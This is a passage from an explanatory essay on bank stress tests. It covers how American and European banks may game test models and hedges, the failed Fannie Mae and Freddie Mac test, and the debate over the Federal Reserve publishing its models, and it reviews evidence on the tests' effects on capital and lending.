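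Banks, meanwhile, complain that their results are too unpredictable. Both complaints can be right, because a correlation doesn't reflect changes that affect every bank equally. Projected trading losses in 2013 and 2014 were highly correlated across the six banks that took that part of the test throughout, but the line fitted to them shifted up by about $2 billion per bank, apparently because the Federal Reserve had changed the market shock. An analyst could have predicted which banks would lose most but badly misjudged how much capital each would need.

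### Window dressing and real changes

A test starts from a bank's balance sheet on a known date, such as the end of 2025 for the 2026 American test. If the supervisor projected a 9% loss rate on business loans, Bank A could avoid 4.5 billion of projected losses by selling its 50 billion of such loans just before that date. If it bought them back in January, it would face the same risk as before for almost the whole year.

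Comparing tested banks with untested ones helps separate the effects of the test from those of the economy. Tested American banks lowered their dividends significantly more than untested ones, according to Neretina and co-authors, who cite a 2018 version of *An examination of bank behavior around Federal Reserve stress tests* (Cornett, Minnick and colleagues, 2020). The lower dividends look like a real improvement, unless the banks paid the money out soon after the test.

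Another study, *Bank Stress Testing*, found that large trading banks raised their capital ratios relative to other banks after the tests began, which suggests that the tests led them to hold more capital. These banks also made more cautious capital plans than others, yet failed the tests more often. The study found no evidence that lobbying or connections with regulators got banks more lenient treatment in the numerical part of the test.

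Better capital ratios don't rule out window dressing, because a bank can raise its capital and also make its balance sheet look safer before the test. Barr (2025) predicted in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* that banks would do more window dressing once they could see the Federal Reserve's models in detail.

### How European banks' models changed

European banks project their own losses, which gives them a more direct way to improve their results. *Modeling Your Stress Away*, a paper by two Federal Reserve economists, Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018), compared the 2014 and 2016 tests. In a presentation on the paper, *Discussion Modelling Your Stress Away*, the ECB economist Kok (2018) described the suspicion that banks systematically change their models to minimise losses in the adverse scenario.

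The banks don't publish their models, so Niepmann and Stebunovs estimated them from the results. The EBA publishes each bank's projected loss rates by country, year, scenario and type of borrower. For 50 banks, they fitted the equation

log(l ÷ (1 − l)) = a + b × F.

In this equation, l is the projected loss rate, and F combines economic growth, unemployment and inflation in a country into one number. The number a captures how high the bank's projected losses generally are, and b captures how strongly they respond to the economy. Niepmann and Stebunovs estimated these numbers separately for each test, then put the 2014 models through the 2016 test and vice versa. The table gives the banks' total credit losses in the adverse scenario:

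| Scenario and loans | With 2014 models, € billion | With 2016 models, € billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 253.8 | 387.5 |
| 2016 | 237.1 | 178.9 |

Compared with the 2014 models, banks' 2016 models projected losses about a quarter lower with the 2016 scenario and loans, but about 50% higher for the 2014 test. Each year's models gave the lower losses in the test the banks had used them for. This looks more like tailoring models to each test than a general rise in optimism, which would have lowered the 2016 models' projections for both tests.

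The same pattern appeared at individual banks. Those whose losses would have risen most because of the new scenario tended to have the model changes that reduced losses most. This held after Niepmann and Stebunovs allowed for changes in how risky each bank's loans were, measured by risk weights. Model changes also offset more of the scenario's effect in countries where a bank had more of its loans, as one would expect if the bank was trying to reduce its total losses.

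Model changes reduced projected losses by an average of 1.7% of a bank's CET1 capital, excluding the part of the reduction that changes in risk could explain. For the ten banks that gained most, the average was 15%. Bank A has 60 billion of CET1 capital, so these reductions would be worth about 1 billion and 9 billion, or 0.2 and 1.8 percentage points of its capital ratio. The gain was small for most banks but large enough to change how supervisors would see a few of them.

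Investors also seem to have noticed the model changes. In the two days after the 2016 results, share prices did better at banks whose changes had reduced their projected losses more. The cost of insuring these banks' debt tended to rise, particularly at banks with little spare capital, though it should have fallen if investors had thought the banks were safer. Niepmann and Stebunovs concluded that investors expected lower capital requirements, which are good for shareholders and bad for lenders. But the evidence on insurance costs is statistically weak, and the share price result comes from only 32 banks.

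There are two reasons to be cautious about the finding as a whole. Niepmann and Stebunovs can't separate the changes banks made on their own from those that came out of negotiations with supervisors. The 2016 models also predicted actual loan losses about as well as the 2014 models, and slightly better on some measures, so some banks may have been correcting poor models.

The method can also exaggerate the pattern. Suppose a bank projects losses of 10 in both tests and never changes its model. If the researchers wrongly estimate that its 2014 model would have projected 12 in the 2016 scenario, they will conclude that the new scenario raised its losses, giving it a motive to game the test, and that a model change brought them back down. Niepmann and Stebunovs got similar results when they measured the model changes on the 2014 scenario and loans, so such errors probably don't explain the whole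 pattern.

A comparison with actual losses is more convincing. Niepmann and Stebunovs cite a study of Germany by Behn, Haselmann and Vig, who examined banks that began using their own models to calculate ordinary capital requirements. Loans made using these models had lower risk weights than other loans, but defaulted more often and caused higher losses. The study was not about stress tests, but the banks had the same incentive to make their loans look safe.

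### Hedges against a deep recession

An American bank can't choose the Federal Reserve's model, but it can buy financial instruments that reduce the losses the model projects. According to Barr, some banks in the late 2010s used "macro hedges", many of which would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. These hedges reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars.

The hedges were cheap because investors thought such a recession extremely unlikely. Suppose Bank A buys a one-year option that pays 2 billion if share prices fall by half. If investors put the chance of that at 1%, a fair price is about 20 million. But the Federal Reserve's scenario can include a fall that large, and the 2026 scenario included one of 58%. If the test counts the hedge, it subtracts the full 2 billion from Bank A's projected losses, because the scenario assumes that share prices fall that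 far. This lowers Bank A's stress capital buffer by up to 0.4 percentage points, so an option that cost 20 million reduces its capital requirement by up to 2 billion.

In a real downturn, the bank would have to keep renewing this protection as it became more expensive. If the option expired after share prices had dropped by a third, investors might see a 20% chance of the payout in the following year, and a new option would cost 400 million. The bank would have to find that money just as its borrowers were defaulting. If it let the protection lapse, it would have neither the hedge nor the capital that the hedge had replaced. For this reason, Barr argued that the hedges weren't credible protection.

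Not every recession hedge is gaming. A bank would really have less risk if it bought protection for several years, at a price fixed in advance, from a seller likely to survive the recession. A supervisor therefore has to ask how long the hedge lasts and who would have to pay, as well as how much it would pay in the scenario.

Barr says supervisors eventually dealt with such attempts through the supervisory process, but he doesn't name the banks or explain what the supervisors did. The example suited his argument against publishing the Federal Reserve's models, but as the Fed's former head of bank supervision, he was also in a good position to know.

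### The test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept passing

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from American lenders and guarantee them for investors. By mid-2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of home loans. Their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), had run a stress test on them since 2002. Prominent economists concluded that if the two companies met the test's standard, their risk of insolvency was "effectively zero".

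*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, by Frame, Gerardi and Willen, reports that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac both reported far more capital than their stress test required in all 24 quarters it was in force, up to June 2008. The government took control of them in September 2008 because they were insolvent, and they eventually needed $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

OFHEO estimated its model on mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it or added new variables. The law required it to disclose the test in full, so it published the scenarios, equations and parameter estimates in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Frame and colleagues think this requirement may be one reason OFHEO didn't update the model, because any important change would have been an administrative burden.

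Meanwhile, borrowers' behaviour changed. In the data from before 2000, a borrower whose loan covered more than 90% of the home's price was about four times as likely to default as one whose loan covered less than 60%. By the end of 2008, the first borrower was 16 times as likely to default. During the crisis, defaults were four to five times as high as the model predicted, even when Frame and colleagues ran it with the actual house prices and interest rates.

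They then worked out how much capital the test would have required with better models. The table covers only the companies' 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of their business. For comparison, the legal minimum was 0.45% of the value of the guaranteed mortgages.

| Model | First estimate above 0.45% | Estimate when the government took over |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | Third quarter of 2008 | 0.51% |
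| Re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.70% |
| Re-estimated, with more information on borrowers and local conditions | Near the end of 2007 | About 3.7% |

Updating the model would have given OFHEO a warning less than a year before the rescue. The warning would have come that late partly because of the scenario, in which house prices rose slightly for ten quarters and then fell 11% from their peak. Actual prices fell almost 18%. With the actual price path and the best of the three models, the warning would have come about two years before the rescue.

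The test also ignored loans that the companies had not yet bought, and more than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. Today's bank tests avoid part of this problem by assuming that a bank replaces loans as they mature, but they can still miss a move into riskier loans.

Critics of disclosure, including Barr, cite this case. It shows how a published model can become outdated, but it is weaker evidence of gaming. Frame and colleagues show that the model missed growing risks, but not that the companies chose loans because the model would miss their risks. They found only a modest decline in the companies' lending standards. The stress test also required less capital than the separate legal minimum throughout the period, so the companies had little to gain from improving their results.

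### When every bank follows the same model

Banks that learn which assets do best in the supervisor's model may all buy the same ones. Suppose the model projects that a certain type of loan will lose 4% in a recession, but the true figure is 10%. If ten banks each move 20 billion into these loans, the test understates losses by 1.2 billion at each bank and 12 billion in total. The banks would also take these losses at the same time, and any rush to sell the loans would add to them.

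*United They Fall*, a paper on bank risk since the financial crisis, argues that a common scenario announced in advance gives every bank the same incentive. It quotes a 2017 Federal Register notice warning that publishing every detail of the models could make the largest banks' assets more alike and the financial system more vulnerable. Barr adds that banks might neglect their own risk models and concentrate on the Federal Reserve's, creating what he calls a "model monoculture". A risk that the shared model missed might then go unnoticed.

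There are some signs that banks pay close attention to the supervisor's model. Niepmann and Stebunovs cite a 2016 study by Gallardo and co-authors, which found that US test results had become stable enough for banks to estimate the Federal Reserve's projections more precisely. The more sophisticated banks then managed their spare capital more aggressively. This is evidence that banks plan around the test, but they could do so without buying the same assets.

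Glasserman and Tangirala found that the projected loan losses of the four largest banks converged between 2009 and 2014. This is weak evidence of crowding, because the Federal Reserve's models produced the projections and it is hard to tell from total losses which loans each bank held. A 2017 analysis by Covas, which Niepmann and Stebunovs cite, offers some evidence against a monoculture. It found persistent differences between the banks' own projections and the Federal Reserve's, which should have largely disappeared if banks had copied the official models.

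To show crowding, researchers would need to find that tested banks, but not untested ones, moved into the assets whose losses the official models most underestimated. Until recently, banks could only partly see which assets those were. According to Barr, when the Federal Reserve proposed publishing its models in 2025, it acknowledged that gaming would increase but didn't try to estimate how much this would reduce banks' capital.

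## Should banks see the models and scenarios in advance?

Banks have a strong claim to see the models as long as the results set their legal capital requirements. But a bank that can see a model can exploit its mistakes, so supervisors who publish their models need another check that banks can't prepare for. The Federal Reserve kept many details of its models secret until October 2025, when it published the equations. Under rules it adopted in September 2026, it must ask for public comment on the scenarios every year and on any important change to the models.

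### The case for publishing

Before imposing a binding requirement, an American agency normally publishes a draft, invites comments and responds to them. A stress capital buffer is a binding requirement, and for some banks it is larger than the 4.5% minimum. Yet for years the Federal Reserve calculated it with models that nobody outside the Fed could fully examine.

A bank that thought its buffer was wrong could ask the Federal Reserve to reconsider, but it couldn't see the calculation it was disputing, and the Fed itself decided the outcome. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, named the lack of an appeals process as one of the problems the reform should fix, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

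Publishing the models also lets outsiders find errors in them. Otherwise, if the Fed's model overstates the losses on one type of loan, a bank that sees only its total losses may never learn why they are so high. PwC's *Fed stress test scenarios and SCB freeze* (2026) notes that the Federal Reserve has already corrected an error in its published documentation. An error in documentation is less serious than an error in a model, but outsiders can now look for both.

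Publication should also make the requirement work better as an incentive. A capital requirement that rises with risk is partly a price on risk, and a bank can't respond to a price it learns only after making the loans. A bank that knows the equations can estimate how much capital a new line of lending will require and decide whether the lending is worth it. 鲍 reported that two of the main banking associations welcomed the final rule for a similar reason, saying it would help banks plan their capital more prudently.

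Senator Elizabeth Warren opposes giving banks this kind of predictability. "Certainty is the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide," she said in July 2025, according to Banking Dive. But a bank that knows exactly how the Federal Reserve will calculate its capital requirement still doesn't know when the next recession will come. Her objection is a stronger argument against publishing the scenario, because a bank that knows which recession the test will assume can prepare for that one and neglect the others.

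### The case for secrecy

Michael Barr, the Fed governor who voted against publication, makes the most detailed case against it. He argues, among other things, that banks will game the test. Some seem to have done so already, but nobody has measured how much more banks would game it if they had the full equations.

Barr also expects public comments to only push requirements down. Banks have a reason to report errors that raise their requirements and to keep quiet about errors that lower them. Suppose a model contains ten errors, each worth 0.1 percentage points of a bank's capital ratio. Five make the test too harsh and five make it too lenient, so they cancel out. If banks report only the five that make it too harsh and the Federal Reserve fixes them, the model has fewer errors, but its result is 0.5 points too lenient.

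The first round of comments on scenarios fits this pattern only loosely. Afterwards, the Federal Reserve (2026) made the market shock smaller for some assets but kept most of the scenario as proposed. A few more years of comments would show whether the changes are mostly in the same direction. Critics of banks can comment too, but they have much less money at stake and few of them employ teams of stress test modellers.

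A slow process is also a problem when risks change quickly. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's regulator published its model in full and then left it unchanged while borrowers' behaviour changed. Barr fears the same will happen to the Fed's models, because each important change must now go through a public review. He also doubts that the Fed has enough staff to publish everything, answer the comments and run the test on time. In February 2026, when the Fed froze banks' buffers while it considered comments, Barr said the tests were already stagnating. The freeze was a one-off measure during the switch to the new system, so it is weak evidence about normal years.

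Barr's concern about banks' own risk management is harder to test. A bank that doesn't know the official model has to think about what could go wrong and keep some spare capital in case the result is bad. Once it can calculate the result, it may spend less on its own models and hold less spare capital. Bank A has 8.5 billion more capital than its requirement. If it decided that 3 billion of spare capital was enough, it could pay out 5.5 billion even if its requirement stayed the same. Barr considers that a loss of safety, while banks would say that secrecy had been forcing them to hold capital that no rule required.

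Publication is also harder to reverse than secrecy, because the Fed can't make banks forget a model it has published. Barr therefore thought the Fed should have asked for comments on whether to publish before it released the details. The damage from a mistaken release would fade over time, but only if the Fed kept changing its models.

### How secrecy can make banks too cautious

The economists Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams modelled this trade-off in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023). They agree that secrecy deters gaming but show that it can also deter lending that would benefit society. A bank that doesn't know how the supervisor will judge a loan may decide not to make it.

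A simplified example shows how this works. Let p be the chance that a bank passes if it makes a new type of loan, G its gain if it passes and C its cost if it fails. The bank makes the loan if

p × G > (1 − p) × C.

In a simple example, ten banks are each considering a different type of loan. Six types are good, each worth 3 to society, and four are bad, each worth -5. Each bank knows whether its type is good or bad and would gain 2 from making the loan either way. The supervisor's model passes five of the six good types and one of the four bad ones, and the supervisor blocks any loan that fails.

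If the supervisor publishes the model, banks make the loans that would pass. Five of these loan types are good and worth 15 to society in total, while one is bad and loses 5, for a net gain of 10. The bank with the bad type is gaming the test, because it makes loans that it knows are bad but will pass.

If the model is secret, a bank with good loans knows only that it has a five in six chance of passing. A bank with bad loans has a one in four chance. What they do depends on how much failing would cost them:

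| Supervisor's policy | Cost to a bank of failing | Banks that try | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the model | Any | The six that would pass | 10 |
| Keep it secret | 0.5 | All ten | 10 |
| Keep it secret | 5 | The six with good loans | 15 |
| Keep it secret | 12 | None | 0 |

Secrecy works best in the third row, where the consequences of failing are serious enough to deter banks with bad loans but not those with good ones. When the consequences are minor, every bank takes the risk and secrecy has no benefit. It may even do harm, because four banks fail, and failures can harm society as well as the banks. When the consequences are very serious, even the banks with good loans are deterred.

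Leitner and Williams found that when failing a bank is costly for society, publishing can be better if the bank's own cost of failure is very high or very low. They also found that if the supervisor can choose the pass mark, publishing is better when the supervisor is sufficiently uncertain about the bank's characteristics. In the example, a supervisor who doesn't know whether failing costs a bank 5 or 12 can't tell whether secrecy will give the best result or the worst.

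In reality, American banks no longer pass or fail in quite this way. A poor result raises a bank's capital requirement, which costs the bank more or less depending on how much spare capital it has. The complaints about the old system, when the Fed could block payouts, suggest that secrecy made some banks cautious, but the hedges some banks bought in the late 2010s suggest that it didn't stop gaming. Secrecy also becomes less effective if the Fed runs a similar test every year, because banks can infer a good deal about the models from their results.

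The case for secrecy is strongest when banks know much more about their loans than the model captures and could exploit large errors in it. Publishing makes the most sense when the model is accurate, or when banks avoid sensible lending because they fear an unpredictable result. To weigh the two, researchers would need to know how much lending banks avoided because of secrecy, which is at least as hard to measure as how much they game the test.

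### From partial disclosure to full publication

As a first compromise, the Federal Reserve (2019) agreed in *Enhanced Disclosure of the Models* to publish fuller descriptions of its models, projected loss rates for groups of similar loans, and loss rates for portfolios of made-up loans. Outsiders could use these to check whether the models produced sensible results, but they couldn't reproduce a bank's result because they didn't have all the equations and coefficients. A coefficient determines how strongly one variable affects another, such as how much an extra percentage point of unemployment raises credit card losses.

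In December 2024 the Federal Reserve announced that it would revise the test. Banking groups sued the Fed that month to get more transparency and a say in how it made the rules. Bowman later complained that the Fed had acted only once a lawsuit was inevitable.

On 24 October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing its stress test models and scenarios in advance, and released the details of the models the same day. According to a staff memo (Federal Reserve, 2025), the documentation would include the models' equations, variables and coefficients. The board approved the proposal 6 to 1, with Barr dissenting (American Banker, *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*). The public had until 22 January 2026 to comment.

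SIFMA (2026) and the other trade groups supported the general direction but wanted the Fed to go further. They asked it to seek comments on every model change, however small, and to specify in the rule what it must tell each bank about that bank's result.

The board adopted the final rule on 30 September 2026, again by 6 votes to 1 with Barr against. On 3 December the banking groups told a federal court in Ohio that they were dropping their case, according to Hill (2026). They had won much of what they wanted, but the court won't decide whether the law required the Fed to publish its models. The question could return if a future board tried to keep the models secret again.

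### What the Fed must publish, and when

As well as requiring yearly comments, the final rule adjusts the test's calendar. It largely follows the proposal, which had this timetable, according to Sullivan & Cromwell (2025), a law firm, and Mondaq's *US Federal Reserve Requests Comment on Proposal to Enhance the Transparency*:

| Proposed deadline | What happens |
|---|---|
| 30 September | The date of the balance sheets that the test will use, previously 31 December |
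| 15 October | The Fed publishes draft scenarios, with at least 30 days for comments |
| 15 February | The Fed publishes the final scenarios |
| 15 May | The Fed publishes its models and its final decision on any material changes |

Under the proposal, a change is material if it would move the projected CET1 ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points at any one bank, or by 0.1 points on average. For Bank A, 0.2 points is 1 billion of capital. The Fed can make smaller changes without asking for comments. But five changes that each raised the average bank's ratio by 0.09 points would together raise it by 0.45 points, and none of them would be material unless the Fed assessed them together. This is the best argument for SIFMA's request, though granting it would slow down every minor correction.

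Moving the balance sheet date from December to September is probably the most useful safeguard against gaming. For the 2026 test, the Fed published its draft scenarios in October 2025 but used balance sheets from the end of December. That gave banks more than two months to rearrange their assets to suit the scenario. With a September date, they would see the draft only after it was too late to change the balance sheet being tested. They could still guess much of the scenario in advance, because the Fed has published numerical guides for the main variables.

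The second market shock also makes hedging against a single shock less effective. Suppose Bank X would lose 9 billion in one shock and 4 billion in the other, and the larger loss counts. A hedge that pays 7 billion in the first shock alone would cut that loss to 2 billion. The 4 billion loss in the second shock would then count, so the hedge would reduce the loss that counts by 5 billion instead of 7. A bank that could predict both shocks could buy a hedge for each.

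Neither safeguard stops a bank from spending years building up loans whose risks the published models underestimate. Supervisors would have to notice the buildup and change the model, and they would have to seek public comment before making a large enough change.

### Will capital requirements fall?

Barr calculated that the Federal Reserve's proposed new models of credit, market and operational risk would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by roughly one percentage point, or about $115 billion of capital. The Fed expects the final changes to have no material effect on total requirements. Both could be right, because Barr's figure excludes the Fed's changes to the revenue model, which lower projected income.

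One of the changes behind Barr's figure is that the new mortgage model has less regional variation in how far house prices fall. Suppose borrowers default owing 60 on homes once worth 100, and selling a home costs 10% of its price. If prices fall by 30% everywhere, the bank gets 63 from each sale, enough to cover the loan. If they fall by 10% in half the country and 50% in the other half, the average fall is still 30%, but the bank gets only 45 in the harder-hit regions and loses 15 on each loan there. A model that uses the average price would miss those losses.

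The new operational risk model no longer depends on economic conditions. That may be a reasonable simplification, since operational losses are only loosely connected to recessions. But Barr wants the test to be conservative where it has to simplify, to compensate for dangers it leaves out, such as the contagion that would follow if several large banks got into trouble together.

The Fed's own estimate was that all the model changes, including those to revenue, would have raised ratios by an average of 0.29 points. Set beside Barr's figure, this implies that the revenue changes offset about 0.7 of the one-point rise. The comparison is rough because the two figures may use different averages, but it shows how much depends on the revenue model:

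| How much of the revenue offset lasts | Rise in projected capital ratio, points | Rise in projected capital, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.29 | 33 |
| Half | 0.65 | 74 |
| None | 1.00 | 115 |

Barr doubts that the offset will last. The new revenue model relies on the industry's own estimates of some income and expenses, so banks have a reason to make those estimates more optimistic. In the 2026 test, the 32 banks' projected net revenue was $719 billion, and overestimating that by even 5% would add about $36 billion, or 0.3 points. When the Fed adopted the final rule, it also asked for comments on how its model of non-interest income, such as fees, could better reflect differences between banks' businesses.

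But a rise in projected capital doesn't always reduce requirements by the same amount. The stress capital buffer can't go below 2.5%, so if a bank is already at that floor, a milder test won't lower its requirement. Bank A is above the floor, so if its projected fall went from 3.3 points to 2.3, its buffer would drop from 3.8% to 2.8%, and its requirement by 5 billion. But many banks are at or near the floor, so the $115 billion is better read as an upper limit on how much these three models could reduce requirements than as a forecast. The second market shock should also raise some requirements.

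Even so, "not material" is a generous description of the original model changes. The Fed's own proposal treats an average change of 0.1 points in projected ratios as material enough to require public comment, and the Fed estimated that these changes would average almost three times that. However, the final models may differ, and the Fed was describing the whole package's effect on requirements, not on projected ratios. The Fed's expectation also covers only the stress test. Barr (2026), in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr*, argued that a separate set of capital proposals, combined with the stress test changes, would lower banks' common equity requirements.

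### Separating the test from the requirement

Barr's alternative, set out in a September 2025 speech, is to stop using the test to set buffers. Most of the dispute would then disappear, because banks would have a weaker claim to comment on the models and much less to gain from gaming them.

The main difficulty is that a supervisor would have to decide to act on a bad result and then defend the decision against a bank that may be able to sue, whereas a buffer based on the test rises automatically. The Bank Policy Institute, one of the groups behind the lawsuit, rejected Barr's plan as poor policy and said it was inconsistent with the law and with commitments the Fed had made to a federal court, Banking Dive reported. The group's members want predictable requirements, and fixed buffers would be more predictable than the stress test. But under the plan, supervisors could also demand more capital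 from individual banks based on a test those banks couldn't examine.

Europe already uses a compromise. The European Banking Authority publishes its method in draft and takes comments, but a bank's result determines only the range within which supervisors set its capital guidance. A bank that slightly lowered its projected losses would often stay in the same range.

The Fed could also publish the models but hold back the scenario. Suppose it published ten equally harsh scenarios and picked one at random after the balance sheet date. A hedge that paid out in only one of them would have a one in ten chance of helping. But a bank's requirement would then depend partly on luck, which is what banks have been complaining about. Averaging all ten results would remove the luck, but it would require running ten tests.

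A less demanding option would be to keep a second set of models secret and not use their results directly to set capital requirements. If a bank's projected losses fell year after year under the published models but not under the secret ones, supervisors would have reason to examine what it had been buying. Over time, the Fed could also use the gap between the two sets of results to estimate roughly how much publishing the models had led banks to game the test.

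## Have stress tests made banks safer, and at what cost?

Stress tests have probably made large banks somewhat safer. Tested banks began lending more cautiously than untested ones, and in Europe supervisors' questions during the test seem to have mattered more than the capital they asked for afterwards. Some risky borrowers had to pay more or find another lender. But a test only helps against the risks it covers. Rising interest rates and a run brought down Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, and the main US test covered neither.

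### How much of the extra capital came from the tests?

Large American banks have raised their common equity ratios from roughly 5% to 12% or more since the financial crisis. Barr says the stress test contributed directly to this. Another Federal Reserve governor, Cook (2026), also credits the tests with making large banks more resilient in *Statement on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*. They are probably right, but they help run the institution that conducts the tests, and the Basel III rules were also raising capital in the same years.

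Without a stress test, Bank A would need a CET1 ratio of 9%, the sum of the 4.5% minimum, a fixed 2.5% buffer and its 2% surcharge. With the test, a stress capital buffer of 3.8% replaces the fixed buffer and raises the total to 10.3%. The test directly adds 1.3 points, or 6.5 billion of capital, to the requirement. It adds nothing at the many banks whose buffer is at the 2.5% floor. This calculation probably understates the effect in the 2010s, when the Federal Reserve could block payouts, and it leaves out any capital that banks hold because they fear a bad result.

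A comparison with Europe doesn't settle the matter either. In a bulletin for the Banque de France, Camara (2025) found that the tests of European banks had become more severe since 2014, and that these banks, including those that were weakest at the start, had raised their solvency ratios by more than their American peers had. European results never fed automatically into capital requirements, so an automatic link doesn't seem necessary for capital to rise. But American banks had already rebuilt much of their capital by 2014, and the ECB took over supervision of the euro area's largest banks that year, so European ratios might have risen faster anyway.

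### Comparing tested banks with untested ones

Researchers try to isolate the effect of stress tests with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose risky loans fall from 40% to 32% of lending at tested banks, and from 36% to 33% at untested ones. The 3-point fall at untested banks is an estimate of the effect of the economy and of rules that apply to all banks. Tested banks had an 8-point fall, so the estimated effect of the test is the remaining 5 points. This estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the test. That is a strong assumption when supervisors test the biggest banks and other new rules also apply specifically to them.

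Acharya, Berger and Roman (2018), in *Lending implications of U.S. bank stress tests*, examined whether tested banks might lend less to risky borrowers to reduce their credit risk, or more to earn the high interest these borrowers pay. The evidence favoured the first prediction. Tested banks reduced the supply of credit, particularly to relatively risky borrowers, and charged more for their loans. They cut back in areas including commercial property and credit card lending. The benefit to banks and the harm to borrowers largely come from the same change, since banks reduce their risk by lending less.

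The most detailed evidence on why tested banks change comes from the 2016 European test. *The disciplining effect of supervisory scrutiny in the EU-wide stress test* (Kok, Müller and colleagues, 2021) uses confidential ECB records to compare tested banks with smaller, untested ones between 2015 and 2017. The average risk weight on credit exposures, the paper's measure of a bank's risk, fell by about 4.2 percentage points at tested banks relative to untested ones.

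Bank A has 500 billion of risk-weighted assets and 900 billion of total assets, so its average risk weight is 55.6%. If that average fell by 4.2 points, its risk-weighted assets would fall to about 462 billion and its capital ratio would rise from 12% to 13% without any new capital. The bank would be safer if it had switched to safer loans, but banks can also lower their risk weights by changing their models. Kok and his co-authors got similar results with other measures of risk, including a rating company's estimates of how likely each bank was to default, so model changes are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The result also held when they compared only the two smallest tested banks and the two largest untested banks in each country.

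During the 2016 test, supervisors spent months challenging projections that looked too optimistic. Kok and colleagues counted the issues they discussed with each bank and measured how long the discussions lasted. Banks with more issues or longer discussions reduced their risk more afterwards, although they hadn't been riskier beforehand. Banks whose results led to higher capital demands, or whose detailed results the authorities published, didn't reduce their risk more than other tested banks. In the later version of the paper, Kok, Müller and colleagues (2023) added that scrutiny reduced risk only at banks that already had a strong risk management culture, which, if true, means the banks that most need correcting may respond least.

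American studies give capital a bigger role. Kok and his co-authors report that Acharya, Berger and Roman argued that tested banks became more prudent mainly because they had to hold more capital. Pierret and Steri's 2018 study, which Kok's team also describes, found that higher capital requirements by themselves encouraged risk-taking and that scrutiny counteracted this. Capital had less chance to change banks' behaviour in Europe, where a test result only informs a supervisor's guidance and the 2016 test had no pass mark. The disagreement between the American studies is harder to explain.

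Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner found no evidence that American banks changed their portfolios after the Federal Reserve published results. This may still be consistent with the other studies, because a bank that expects a test every year may adjust well before the results come out.

### Which borrowers pay for the caution?

Small businesses are worth studying because they are risky borrowers and few can sell bonds instead of taking out bank loans. Cortes, Demyanyk and colleagues (2020), in *Stress tests and small business lending*, compared banks that the tests affected more with banks they affected less. The most affected banks moved their small business lending from riskier areas to safer ones and raised interest rates on small loans. In risky areas, they mostly charged more where they had branches and lent less where they had none. This is probably because a bank with local staff knows its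 borrowers well enough to set a price for the extra capital, while a bank without them finds it easier to leave.

Total credit didn't fall, because smaller banks took over some of the business. That limits the harm to borrowers, but it also makes the gain in safety smaller, because the Federal Reserve doesn't stress test the small banks that now hold any risky loans the large banks gave up. The shift may still be worthwhile, since a small bank's failure usually does less damage than a large one's.

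Banks' own organisations describe a higher cost. *Capital Requirements in Supervisory Stress Tests* (Covas, 2017), a working paper for the Clearing House, an association of large banks, estimated how much capital the tests implicitly required for each type of loan. The requirements for small business loans and home mortgages were far higher than under the Basel standard approach or the banks' internal models. These higher requirements are a good reason to expect less lending, but the estimates don't measure lending itself, and the banks' internal models are a lenient standard of comparison.

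The Bank Policy Institute's *Stress Tests and Capital Surcharges Are Curtailing Lending to Small Businesses* cites Chen, Hanson and Stein, who found that the four largest American banks cut their small business lending sharply after the crisis compared with other banks. Counties where these four had a large presence then had slower growth in jobs and wages, and higher unemployment. These are serious harms, but the study measured the effects of the lending cuts, which could have had several causes. Besides stress tests, the four banks faced new capital surcharges and were recovering from mortgage losses.

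Bassett and Berrospide (2018), in *The Impact of Post Stress Tests Capital on Bank Lending*, compared the capital implied by the Federal Reserve's models with the capital implied by each bank's own models. If Bank A's models projected a fall of 2.5 points in its capital ratio and the Federal Reserve projected 3.3, the gap would be 0.8 points. A larger gap did not appear to hold back loan growth unduly. Both economists worked at the Federal Reserve, and their measure leaves out any effect on lending from caution prompted by the bank's own test. Still, their result fits the finding that the tests changed which lenders served small businesses more than the total amount lent to them.

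### What happened when Europe set a ratio in a hurry

The strongest evidence of harm comes from the EBA's 2011 recapitalisation exercise, which gave banks until June 2012 to reach a 9% core capital ratio. In each country, the EBA selected banks from the largest down until it had covered half of the banking sector, so a medium-sized bank could be included in one country but not in another. This gave Gropp, Mosk and colleagues (2019) an unusually good comparison group for their study, *Banks Response to Higher Capital Requirements*.

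In a summary for a Harvard Law School forum, Mosk (2018) reported that banks in the EBA's exercise raised their capital ratios by 1.9 percentage points more than other banks did. Core capital grew by 19% in both groups, so the whole difference came from cutting risk-weighted assets. Without a comparison group, the growth in capital would have looked like an effect of the exercise.

If Bank A had to increase its capital ratio from 12% to 13.9%, it could raise 9.5 billion of capital or cut its risk-weighted assets by 68 billion. Shareholders often prefer the cut because, when a bank has a lot of debt, much of the benefit of new shares goes to its creditors, whose money becomes safer. Economists call this problem debt overhang. As the theory predicts, banks with more subordinated debt, which ranks behind other debts if a bank fails, were more likely to shrink.

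The exercise also affected companies that borrowed from the banks. Mosk and his co-authors compared how different banks treated the same company, and found that banks in the exercise reduced their supply of syndicated loans, which several banks make together, by 17 percentage points relative to other banks. At companies that relied heavily on the banks in the exercise, growth was 4 points lower for assets, 6 points lower for investment and 5 points lower for sales. Companies without a stock market listing, which find it harder to replace a bank loan, accounted for the result.

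Some of the improvement in banks' capital ratios may also have been cosmetic. Gropp, Mosk and colleagues, in *Supranational Rules, National Discretion*, found that banks increased their regulatory capital without a matching increase in the equity in their accounts. They did this by reducing the adjustments used to calculate regulatory capital from that equity.

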